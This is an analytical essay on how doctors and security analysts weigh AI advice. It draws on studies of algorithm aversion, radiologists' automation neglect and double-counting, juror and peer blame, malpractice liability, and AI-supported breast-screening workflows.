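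Hospitals need to test uncalibrated risk scores locally. Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another to catch 60% of sepsis cases. A hospital that copied another hospital's threshold could get far more false alarms or missed cases than it expected.

**Graded warnings** keep the weaker alarms available, but staff may not read them. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) describes a hospital system with three grades of alert. The system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that set off mandatory alerts, 54% of those that set off warnings and 1% of those that set off reminders. Reminders made up 42% of all alerts. Doctors may have had little choice about the mandatory alerts, so the 97% doesn't show that they agreed with them. If staff ignore the lowest grade, grading has the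 same effect as raising the alarm threshold, except that staff can go back to the weaker alarms later.

**Grouping related alerts** reduces the work without necessarily raising precision. In the table, the 99 correct alarms come from 20 intruders and the 999 false ones from 180 harmless causes, so analysts have 200 cases to investigate instead of 1,098 alarms. Real attacks can produce even larger groups. In November 2021, an intruder took over one server at the supercomputing centre, and that server alone set off 1,100 alerts. But an analyst who wrongly dismisses a case dismisses all its alerts at once.

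Hospitals can group alerts crudely by muting alerts about a patient for some hours after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to reduce the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the model predicted sepsis barely better than chance. They suggest that early false alarms silenced later alerts, closer to when the patient became ill. Muting is probably safer if someone examines the patient after the first alert than if a busy doctor dismisses it.

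**A second AI** can check each alarm before a person sees it. The one in the table dismisses 90% of the false alarms and 5% of the correct ones, so analysts investigate 904 fewer alarms but miss five more attacks. It does better than the higher threshold only because it makes different mistakes from the first detector. Its mistakes might differ if it had new information, such as the backup schedule or a list of systems that need old versions of Java. If it had only the same data, it might well be fooled by the same attacks. Ndichu and colleagues found that researchers have tested few AI screening systems in working security centres, so a buyer should measure how many real attacks the second AI dismisses before letting it hide alarms from analysts.

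## How experts weigh AI advice against their own judgement

Even an AI that seldom raises false alarms may have little influence on a professional who has already formed an opinion. This is partly because people give too little weight to advice in general, including advice from other people.

### Discounting advice from other people

In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) ran three studies of how much weight people gave to other people's advice and a fourth of how much they would pay for it. People favoured their own opinions over the advice. They also judged advisers quickly and revised those judgements unevenly, so an adviser might lose a good reputation more easily than gain one.

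People may discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* suggests that this habit may also be sensible outside the laboratory, where trusting the wrong person can have serious consequences.

People typically move only 30% to 35% of the way towards advice. If the adviser is as accurate as they are and makes independent errors, they should move 50%, but moving 30% is only slightly less accurate. Suppose each estimate has an average squared error of 1. Ignoring the advice leaves the error at 1, averaging the two estimates cuts it to 0.5, and giving the advice a weight of 0.3 cuts it to 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so people who move 30% still get 84% of the possible gain.

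Giving advice too little weight reduces accuracy much more when the adviser is better. If the person's average squared error is 4 and the AI's is 1, the best weight for the AI's advice is 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.8. Someone who gives the AI a weight of 0.3, as they might an ordinary colleague, is left with an error of 2.05, more than two and a half times as large.

### Losing confidence after an error

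Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people abandon algorithms because they see them make mistakes. In their first study, 361 people played the part of admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well business students had done. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

- One group saw 15 forecasts by a statistical model, along with the correct answers.
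- Another made 15 forecasts and saw how accurate they were.
- A third made 15 forecasts and saw both their own results and the model's.
- The fourth skipped this stage.

Everyone then chose whether their pay for ten more students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

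Seeing the model's results lowered people's average confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale. Seeing their own results did not clearly change their confidence in themselves. People should have compared the model's errors with their own. The model's forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentile points, which may have justified some loss of confidence in it, but people's own forecasts missed by 27.

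Dietvorst and colleagues found the same effect when people forecast airline traffic, a task on which human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and another participant, so attachment to one's own opinion can't be the whole explanation. Across the five studies, 83% of the people shown both sets of results saw the model do better, yet this group was still among the least likely to choose it.

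### When people prefer algorithms

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer an algorithm's advice to other people's. They gave participants identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds" (he weighed 164) and guessed again. The advice was the average of earlier participants' guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had processed those guesses.

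| Task | Participants | Weight of advice labelled as an algorithm's | Weight of advice labelled as human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict romantic attraction | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, the researchers on average expected people to prefer human advice.

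Logg and colleagues' results don't contradict those of Dietvorst and colleagues, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the earlier studies, people who had not seen the model's results also chose it more often than the human forecaster. Logg and colleagues' participants preferred the algorithm to human advisers but still under-relied on it. The weights in the table are all below 0.5, even though the advice combined many people's estimates and deserved more weight than one person's guess.

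The preference for algorithms was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and it was also weaker among experts. Logg and colleagues compared 70 national security professionals, who made forecasts regularly, with 301 laypeople. The professionals relied less on the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

Larger reviews also suggest that people's attitudes to AI depend on the circumstances. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from consumer experiments and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Another meta-analysis covered 163 studies, according to MIT Sloan. It found that people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment, two conditions that co-author Jackson Lu explains in MIT's *How we really judge AI*. A doctor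 who regards every patient as a special case might therefore resist an AI even if she considers it accurate.

### The experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (first circulated in 2023, revised in August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how professionals combine an AI's opinion with their own when working in their field. They asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system.

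The radiologists assessed X-rays under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, published in 2019, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the clinical history. It gave a probability for each possible finding. The radiologists also gave probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

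The researchers used three versions of the experiment, because a radiologist who sees a patient twice may remember the first reading:

| Radiologists | What each of them read |
|---|---|
| 159 | 60 patients, 15 in each condition, with no patient repeated |
| 33 | 60 patients in all four conditions, in four sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 35 | 50 patients, first without AI and then with it |

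Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers. A finding counted as present if the average probability they gave it was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment therefore means agreement with the specialists. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (cloudiness in the lungs) and abnormalities of the heart and the central part of the chest.

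The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions and a radiologist's own readings would have beaten 86% of them, so the two together contained more information than the AI alone. Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average the radiologists became no more accurate. Without the AI or the clinical history, their probabilities were off by an average of 22.6 percentage points (counting a finding as 100% if present and 0% if absent). The AI increased this error by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, while the clinical history reduced it by 0.9 points, or 4%.

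The average effect combines gains and losses. The AI's advice made radiologists more accurate when it gave a finding a probability below 20%, but less accurate when the probability was in the middle of the scale. The advice also improved accuracy for radiologists who were unsure on their own and reduced it for those who were already confident that a finding was absent. Too few patients had predictions above 80% to show much about the effect of high predictions.

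Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The researchers offered some radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win $120 for accurate answers, which made no clear difference. Few radiologists expressed distrust either, with only 16% describing the AI as inaccurate in the final survey.

### A formula for combining two opinions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with a formula for combining evidence. It uses odds instead of probabilities. A 75% chance of disease, for example, means odds of 3 to 1. The strength of the AI's evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely its prediction would be if the disease were present than if it were absent. Multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

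log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(odds from the doctor's own information)

The doctor's own odds already include the base rate. The weights she gives to the AI's evidence and to her own are b and d, respectively. Both should be 1 if the likelihood ratio measures only what the AI adds to what she already knows. She shows automation neglect if b is smaller than d, because she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own information, and automation bias if b is larger.

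Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights from the 68 radiologists who assessed the same patients with and without AI. Their best estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. With b at 0.26, AI evidence that should multiply the odds by nine multiplies them by only about 1.8.

They also compared three versions of the formula, which differ in how the doctor allows for overlap between her evidence and the AI's. The version that fitted best assumes that she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own, although both come from the same X-ray, and so counts some of it twice.

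### Why double-counting is more dangerous

Automation neglect and double-counting have different consequences. In an invented example of automation neglect, the odds of disease are even before the examination. The doctor's evidence is 3 to 1 against disease, and the AI has separate evidence that is 9 to 1 in favour. The correct odds are 9 ÷ 3, or 3 to 1 in favour. If the doctor gives the AI's evidence a weight of only 0.4, it counts as 9^0.4, or about 2.4. Her odds are then 2.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.8 to 1, so she still thinks disease is less likely than not and overrules the AI.

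She has missed a chance to correct her diagnosis, but she is no worse off than without the AI, since she would have judged the disease absent anyway. Even the little weight she gave the AI's advice may help her. If she considers a missed disease twice as bad as a false alarm, as the typical radiologist in the experiment did, approximately, she should order follow-up whenever the odds of disease are above 0.5 to 1. The odds were 0.33 to 1 on her own evidence, and the AI's advice raised them to 0.8 to 1, which is high enough for follow-up.

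Automation neglect alone can't make a doctor's decisions worse if she gives her own evidence its full weight. She adjusts her estimate of the odds in the right direction, but not far enough. If the AI's advice still shifts her estimate enough to change her decision, the correct odds must also support the change. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for every combination of the doctor's evidence and the AI's. She may still change a diagnosis that happens to be right, but only when the combined evidence favours changing it.

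Double-counting gives no such protection. Suppose the odds are again even, and the doctor notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The correct odds are now 4 to 1. The AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow, so it adds no new evidence. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies by four again and gets odds of 16 to 1. She then puts the chance of disease at 94%, when it is 80%.

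With even starting odds, the mistake makes her overconfident but may not change her decision. Now suppose the disease is rarer, with starting odds of 1 to 8. Counting the shadow once brings the odds to 4 to 8, so disease is still less likely than not. Counting it twice brings them to 16 to 8, or 2 to 1 in favour, so she would have made a better decision without the AI.

Automation neglect can partly protect her from this mistake. If she gives the repeated evidence a weight of 0.4, her odds are about 0.87 to 1, still on the correct side of even. Training doctors to give AI more weight could therefore do harm unless it also teaches them which evidence the AI has already used.

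Double-counting can even move a doctor in the wrong direction. Suppose that 15% of patients have a finding, and a radiologist puts the chance for this patient at 60% because she sees a strong sign of it. An AI's prediction from the same image should already reflect that sign. If the AI gives only 30%, she should probably lower her estimate. But 30% is twice the base rate, so if she treats the prediction as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate instead. If she gives that evidence full weight, her estimate will rise to about 78%.

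Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how a double-counting radiologist's response to the AI would compare with the correct one:

| Response of a double-counting radiologist | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, but no further than she should go | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
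| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The gains and losses almost cancel out, which is why the AI seemed to have no effect on average. But part of this pattern may come from reading the same X-ray twice. The researchers sorted the assessments partly by the radiologists' unaided answers, and someone who gives an unusually poor answer will tend to do better on a second reading even without AI. The same problem affects the finding about radiologists' own confidence, but not the finding that uncertain AI predictions did harm, because that depends only on what the AI predicted.

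### How reliable the estimates are

The evidence for automation neglect is weaker than the figures of 0.26 and 0.88 suggest. The radiologists gave an average probability of 23% for findings that the specialists judged present in only about 15% of cases. Agarwal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis after converting each radiologist's answers into the rates at which the specialists found disease. The weights became b = 0.60 and d = 0.64, which are too close to show clearly that the radiologists neglected the AI more than their own information. They seem to have given both too little weight. The double-counting version still fitted better than the other two.

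The lower value of d matters because the proof that automation neglect is harmless requires d to equal 1, meaning that people give their own evidence full weight. Suppose a doctor's own odds are 0.4 to 1, and she orders follow-up above 0.5 to 1. The AI then gives an uninformative prediction. If seeing it makes her give her own evidence a weight of only 0.64, her odds rise to 0.4^0.64, or about 0.56 to 1, and she orders follow-up that she would rightly have skipped without the AI.

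The AI's advantage also depends on whose answers are treated as correct. When the researchers replaced the five specialists' answers with those of the other radiologists in the experiment, the AI ranked only between the 43rd and 48th percentiles. The AI may have agreed unusually well with the specialists, or the radiologists may have shared some of the same mistakes. Even by this standard, an ideal combination of the AI's and radiologists' judgements would have ranked above the 60th percentile, so the radiologists could still have benefited from the AI.

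The AI also affected individuals differently. On the two main findings, 48% of the radiologists became more accurate with it. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data using 15 findings and treating each answer as a yes or no. Average accuracy rose from 90.09% to 90.61% with the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more. Martin's measure treats underconfidence and overconfidence alike, so this result doesn't show that overconfidence was the problem. The link was no longer statistically significant when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight, or when the analysis included only the 159 who never saw a patient twice.

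### When experts know something the AI doesn't

A doctor who overrules an AI may have information the AI lacks, as in Meehl's broken-leg example. In the example of automation neglect, suppose the patient's history makes the doctor's evidence 20 to 1 against disease instead of 3 to 1. The correct odds of disease are then 9 to 20, and she is right to overrule the AI. Someone who saw only the X-ray and the AI's prediction might wrongly conclude that she was under-relying on the AI.

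The radiologists had useful information that the AI's predictions did not capture. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved their accuracy. When they worked without AI, they also gave higher probabilities to patients who had the finding than to those who didn't, even among patients for whom the AI's predictions were similar.

To separate this knowledge from bias, Agarwal and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from both the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided answers. The model could therefore use information that the radiologist had and the AI lacked, provided her unaided answers reflected it. The researchers then compared the model's answer with the one she gave after seeing the AI's predictions. A radiologist who overruled the AI for good reasons should have come close to the model's answer.

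The harm from uncertain predictions is stronger evidence of bias because it doesn't depend on this model. A radiologist who correctly uses all her information, including any private information, can ignore an AI prediction that adds nothing, so seeing predictions may mislead her in a particular case but can't make her less accurate on average. The radiologists became less accurate on average when the AI was uncertain, and private information can't explain that.

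Knowledge that radiologists' unaided answers did not reveal could still explain some of the low weight on the AI's advice, because the statistical model misses it. In ordinary practice, radiologists may also know more than they did in the study. For example, none of the patients in the study had earlier X-rays, so nobody could check whether a shadow had been there for years.

Overrides are hard to judge without an experiment, as evidence from a working hospital system shows. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) covers nearly 400 radiologists who read more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have become less careful. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots and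 others almost none. Unless their patients differed greatly, they can't all have been relying on the AI appropriately.

Goldsmith-Pinkham also looked at follow-up scans of patients whose radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found. In 54% of the follow-up scans done within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but 54% is not the error rate for these overrides, because treatment could have dissolved some of the clots and not every patient has a second scan.

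Agarwal and colleagues considered one more explanation, that fear of liability makes radiologists willing to raise their estimate of disease after seeing the AI's prediction but not to lower it. The results don't fit this, because radiologists did lower their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. But the radiologists were reading old cases for a study, so no patient could sue them for missing a disease.

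## Blame, reputation and the law

In ordinary practice, a doctor may act against her own opinion of an AI's advice because patients can sue her and colleagues can think less of her. She may order another scan after a warning she believes is false, in case a lawyer later asks why she ignored it. She may also avoid using a chatbot in front of a colleague, even if she believes it would improve her decision. In both cases she may have judged the AI correctly, so teaching her how accurate it is would change little.

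### What colleagues think

*Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group, rated a doctor in a short written story. Each clinician read one of three versions, chosen at random, in which the doctor used no AI, used generative AI (the kind behind chatbots) as the main aid to the decision, or used it only to verify the decision. In all three, the doctor assessed a patient with diabetes and recommended the same new drug.

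| Average rating | No AI | AI as main aid | AI as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 3.79 | 4.99 |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 3.71 | 4.94 |
| Quality of the patient's experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.08 | 3.72 |

Using AI only as a check removed a little over half of the penalty for clinical skill (1.20 of 2.14 points).

Half of the skill score came from a question about how appropriate the recommendation was. Clinicians' answers to it closely tracked their answers about the doctor's skill, so they probably thought the same drug was a worse choice when AI had helped to choose it. Yet they also thought generative AI could help make such assessments accurate. They rated its usefulness at 4.30 out of 7, and that of a version customised for Johns Hopkins at 4.96.

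Some of the penalty may be reasonable. Choosing a diabetes drug is routine work, and a doctor who needs AI for it may well be less skilled than one who doesn't. But the penalty also gives a skilled doctor a reason to avoid AI that would help her patients, especially if she depends on colleagues for referrals. She could instead use AI without telling anyone, but then her colleagues couldn't check its advice.

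The penalty probably matters most when using AI is optional, because if a department runs AI on every scan, its use isn't evidence of an individual radiologist's skill. The experiment didn't test what colleagues think of a doctor who consults an AI and then rejects its advice.

Attitudes may have changed since the clinicians answered in August and September 2024. Over 80% of American physicians now use AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, according to American Medical Association (AMA) figures reported by Pennic (2026) in *AMA Survey*. Doctors who use AI may judge other users less harshly, though 88% of those in the AMA's survey were concerned that AI could erode doctors' skills. The Johns Hopkins sample may also have been unusual, since most of the roughly 4,000 clinicians invited did not take part.

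### What jurors think

Jurors may punish a doctor for ignoring AI. In a 2025 study led by Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one case the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in another a lung cancer that killed the patient. The jurors received different information about the AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* gives most of the results for the brain bleed:

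| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also found no bleed | 50% |
| The AI also found no bleed, and jurors saw how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist dismissed it | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the 72.9% figure, and also that 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the lung cancer. This is good evidence that a correct flag hurts the radiologist's defence. There is little evidence that a wrong all-clear helps it, because the difference between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

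Jurors can reasonably expect more care from a radiologist who has received a warning, but they hear only about a warning that turned out to be correct. If a radiologist dismisses 200 warnings over several years and 198 of them are false, a jury may hear about one of the two correct warnings and never learn about the 198 false ones.

Telling jurors the AI's error rate supplies some of that missing information, and made them more lenient towards radiologists who had dismissed a correct flag. Bernstein attributes this to people assuming that AI is always right until they learn that it makes mistakes. This explanation works less well for cases in which the radiologist had agreed with the AI. If jurors in those cases learned that the AI's all-clears were rarely wrong, they may have decided that the bleed was hard to see and that accepting the all-clear was reasonable.

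Bernstein and other researchers then tested whether it matters if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, published in March 2026, 282 people read about a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged and the radiologist had dismissed. The patient received a drug that made the bleeding dangerous and suffered permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result, and in the other, both before and after.

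When the radiologist read the scan once, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist read it twice. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes jurors as "almost 50% more likely" to side with the patient after a single reading, but these counts give 41%. The 53% is close to the earlier study's 56% for a radiologist without AI, so reading the scan before seeing the AI's result may remove most of the extra blame. The study can't show whether jurors cared more about the independent first opinion or the extra effort.

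The radiologist made the same mistake and the patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so adopting two readings might make a hospital easier to defend in court without helping it find more bleeds.

These vignette studies may not predict real verdicts, because participants read a short description and answered a question, whereas real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers for both sides and then deliberate. Researchers use invented cases because most malpractice claims are settled privately, and those that reach court take years. Bettelheim reports that few legal precedents exist for how AI affects malpractice in a field like radiology.

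### Which way the incentives push

The jury results give a rough idea of how fear of a lawsuit could change a doctor's decisions. As with alarms, a test is worth ordering when the chance of disease, p, exceeds the cost of the test divided by the cost of a miss. For a doctor who thought only of herself, and if every missed case led to a trial, that would be when

p > c ÷ (qL),

where c is what the test costs her, q the chance that jurors would blame her for the miss and L what losing would cost her.

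Suppose losing is 20 times as bad for her as ordering a test. The mock jurors' answers about the brain bleed then imply these thresholds:

| AI's result | q | She orders a test if the chance of disease is above |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 8.9% |
| Flag | 72.9% | 6.9% |
| All-clear | 50% | 10% |
| All-clear, error rate disclosed to jurors | 33% | 15% |

If a doctor puts the chance of a bleed at 8% after considering the AI's flag on a scan, she orders a test that she would have skipped for an equally risky patient without AI. The figure of 20 is invented, and a lower one would better reflect that many patients never sue, but a flag lowers the threshold by about 23% whatever the figure is. If doctors reasoned this way, flags would change their decisions only in borderline cases, but a frightened doctor might order a test after every flag.

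Such defensive testing exposes patients to anxiety and unnecessary procedures. It also makes reliance harder to measure, because a hospital's records would show that the doctor accepted the AI's warning even if she never believed it.

Disclosing the AI's error rates protects a doctor who has good reason to dismiss a flag. But the last row suggests that disclosure also makes it legally safer to accept an all-clear, which could lead doctors to miss diseases that the AI has missed. A hospital that wants to reduce defensive testing should watch for this.

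Fear of what colleagues will think discourages a doctor from consulting an AI, but once the AI has given a warning, fear of jurors discourages her from dismissing it. If the tool is optional, she can avoid both risks by never opening it. She still faces pressure to accept its warnings if her hospital requires her to use it.

### What patients think

Doctors may also worry that patients will trust them less if they use AI. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked members of the German public to imagine four visits to an eye doctor. In some versions, the AI only highlighted features in images of the eye (descriptive support). In others, it also suggested a diagnosis (diagnostic support).

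In the first experiment, with 489 participants, average trust in the doctor's decisions was 5.37 out of 7 with descriptive support and 5.00 with diagnostic support. Participants who read about diagnostic support also thought the decision was more likely to neglect what was unique about them as patients. But the two groups did not clearly differ in their willingness to follow the doctor's advice (5.62 and 5.42).

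The second experiment, with 570 participants, also varied when the doctor saw the AI's output. Diagnostic support again lowered trust when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together. When the doctor assessed the images first, trust no longer differed clearly between the two kinds of support. In written comments, participants worried that wrong AI output would bias the doctor's judgement, so their concern was partly about over-reliance. A doctor who judges first can truthfully tell patients that she formed her own opinion.

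The trust gap was between two uses of AI, so its disappearance doesn't show that patients trust a doctor with AI as much as one without it. The participants also only imagined the visits. Someone facing a real operation might care more about how the doctor reached her decision, or only about whether it is right.

American patients may be more comfortable with AI than their doctors are. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) reports on a November 2026 survey in which most Americans were comfortable with AI contributing to their care, as long as humans oversaw it. Doctors who avoid AI because they expect patients to object may therefore be overestimating the objections. But doctors may have good reasons to be less comfortable, because they see more of the AI's mistakes and may be held responsible for them.

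### Who should be liable

In November 2026 the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital or insurer requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants the organisations behind that requirement to be held responsible for harmful errors.

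The AMA's main argument is that doctors shouldn't have to be the safeguard against patient harm from AI when much of its development and use is outside their control, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). For example, an AI may misjudge how urgent a case is before the doctor knows about the patient, or recommend a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't check. Making developers and hospitals pay for the errors they can prevent gives them a reason to prevent those errors.

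The AMA also argued in comments on the White House's AI plans that fear of liability makes doctors hesitate to adopt AI. There is some evidence that the public blames doctors first. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered doctors more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators.

Contracts can shift responsibility to doctors too. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama involving software that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer wasn't liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's proposals also target indemnification clauses, in which a customer typically agrees to cover a vendor's legal costs.

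The shield could encourage over-reliance. Suppose a doctor disagrees with an AI and, after considering its advice, correctly puts her own chance of being right at 60% and the AI's at 40%. She should overrule it. But if the law protects her when she follows wrong advice and not when she rejects correct advice, following the AI is legally safer for her. If she does, the patient's chance of a correct decision falls from 60% to 40%. This risk would depend largely on whether courts treated a careful decision to overrule the AI as using it "as intended".

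Shielding doctors from liability could also leave an injured patient with no one to sue if the developer escapes liability too, as one did in Alabama. The AMA's demand for mandatory insurance would help only if the law also made someone other than the doctor liable.

The shield is also in some tension with doctors' claim to the final say. The AMA has adopted policies to keep AI in support of physicians' judgement, and a speaker on one of its panels told doctors that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", according to Medical Economics. A doctor who insists on making the decision can't easily disclaim all responsibility for it. The AMA could reply that doctors should answer for their own judgement but not for data they never saw.

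The case for protecting doctors from liability is therefore strongest when a doctor had no real opportunity to check or reject the AI's output, because the protection then gives her no extra reason to accept bad advice. It is weaker when she could have checked an ordinary recommendation. New laws may also be less necessary than the AMA expects. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do.

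### Blame in security teams

None of the studies of security teams described so far measured how blame affects analysts' use of AI. The medical results may not apply to analysts, because a patient can sue a doctor, but customers and regulators usually pursue the company after a data breach. An analyst is more likely to fear blame from her manager than a lawsuit.

When a security analyst closes an alert as harmless, the ticket records her decision. If the alert was a real intrusion, the company may discover this months later, when her note is the easiest mistake to find. If she escalates a false alarm instead, a senior colleague loses some time and she seems cautious. Fear of blame should therefore make her escalate alerts she believes are false, much as doctors order scans to protect themselves from blame.

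This caution can waste a lot of time. If ten analysts each escalate ten extra false alarms a day, and each alarm takes 15 minutes to investigate, their senior colleagues lose 25 hours a day between them. Some real attacks would probably wait longer for attention as a result.

Other incentives have the opposite effect. A manager who rewards analysts for closing tickets quickly gives them a reason to dismiss warnings and accept all-clears. An analyst who accepts a wrong all-clear can also point out that the AI made the same mistake, although nobody seems to have tested whether managers accept that excuse. Microsoft's phishing trial can't show which incentives are stronger, because its analysts earned points for correct answers and didn't risk their jobs by missing an attack.

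A security manager could check the team's records for signs of defensive escalation. If analysts escalate more alerts after a widely publicised breach and a smaller share turn out to be real, while the software and the mix of alerts stay the same, the analysts may be protecting themselves. When the team reviews a missed attack, the manager could also count how many similar warnings the analyst had correctly closed. Mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists when they were told error rates, and this count might similarly help a manager tell a careless decision from a reasonable one that turned out badly.

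## Deciding which cases go to the AI, the person or both

Doctors and analysts can misuse an AI's advice only on the cases they see. A hospital or security team can therefore reduce both under-reliance and over-reliance by changing which cases people review and when they see the AI's advice, without changing anyone's opinion of AI.

### Five ways to divide the work

In breast screening, for example, many programmes have two radiologists read every scan, and an AI can replace, direct or follow either of them. The table shows the estimated number of human readings per 1,000 scans under each design, excluding the meetings where radiologists settle disagreements. The last three estimates use figures from Swedish and German screening.

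| Design | How it works | Human readings per 1,000 scans | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser on every case | Both radiologists see the AI's opinion as they read | 2,000 | Advice can sway a reader before she has formed a view |
| Second reader | One radiologist and the AI read each scan separately | 1,000 | Every scan loses its second human reader |
| Sorting the queue | The AI's risk score decides whether one or two radiologists read | 1,100 | Low-scoring scans lose their second human reader |
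| Safety net | Radiologists read first, and the AI objects if they clear a scan it finds highly suspicious | 2,000, plus about 9 second looks | Saves no time |
| Selective automation | The AI clears normal-looking scans alone, and two radiologists read the rest | 866 | Nobody can correct a wrong all-clear |

In most of the experiments described so far, the AI gave advice on every case. This lets a doctor use knowledge the AI lacks, but she has to weigh its advice against her own judgment each time. The 227 radiologists who worked this way became no more accurate on average.

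If the AI is a second reader, nobody has to weigh its opinion until it disagrees with the radiologist's. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, which Eisemann and colleagues summarise, one radiologist plus an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4% fewer women. The study also tested the AI as a third reader. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and any scan above a set risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This also did better than ordinary double reading. Under-reliance can still occur in the discussion, because radiologists can dismiss a scan that only the AI flagged.

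Sorting seems the mildest use of AI when people reach the end of the queue, because a person still makes every decision. If a security team instead ignores two-thirds of its alerts for lack of time, the AI's ranking determines which alerts nobody reads. In practice, this is selective automation, but nobody has chosen the threshold.

### A score that sets the number of readers

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe MASAI, a Swedish trial that tested sorting by randomly assigning 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Earlier studies of the same software had found 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers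 in that top tenth, so the second reading went to the scans most likely to show cancer.

Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. On scans scoring 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first looked at the images without the marks. The riskiest 1% of scans had an extra flag. Following the AI was the default for these scans, because radiologists had instructions to recall the women unless the alarm was obviously false.

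Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results:

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

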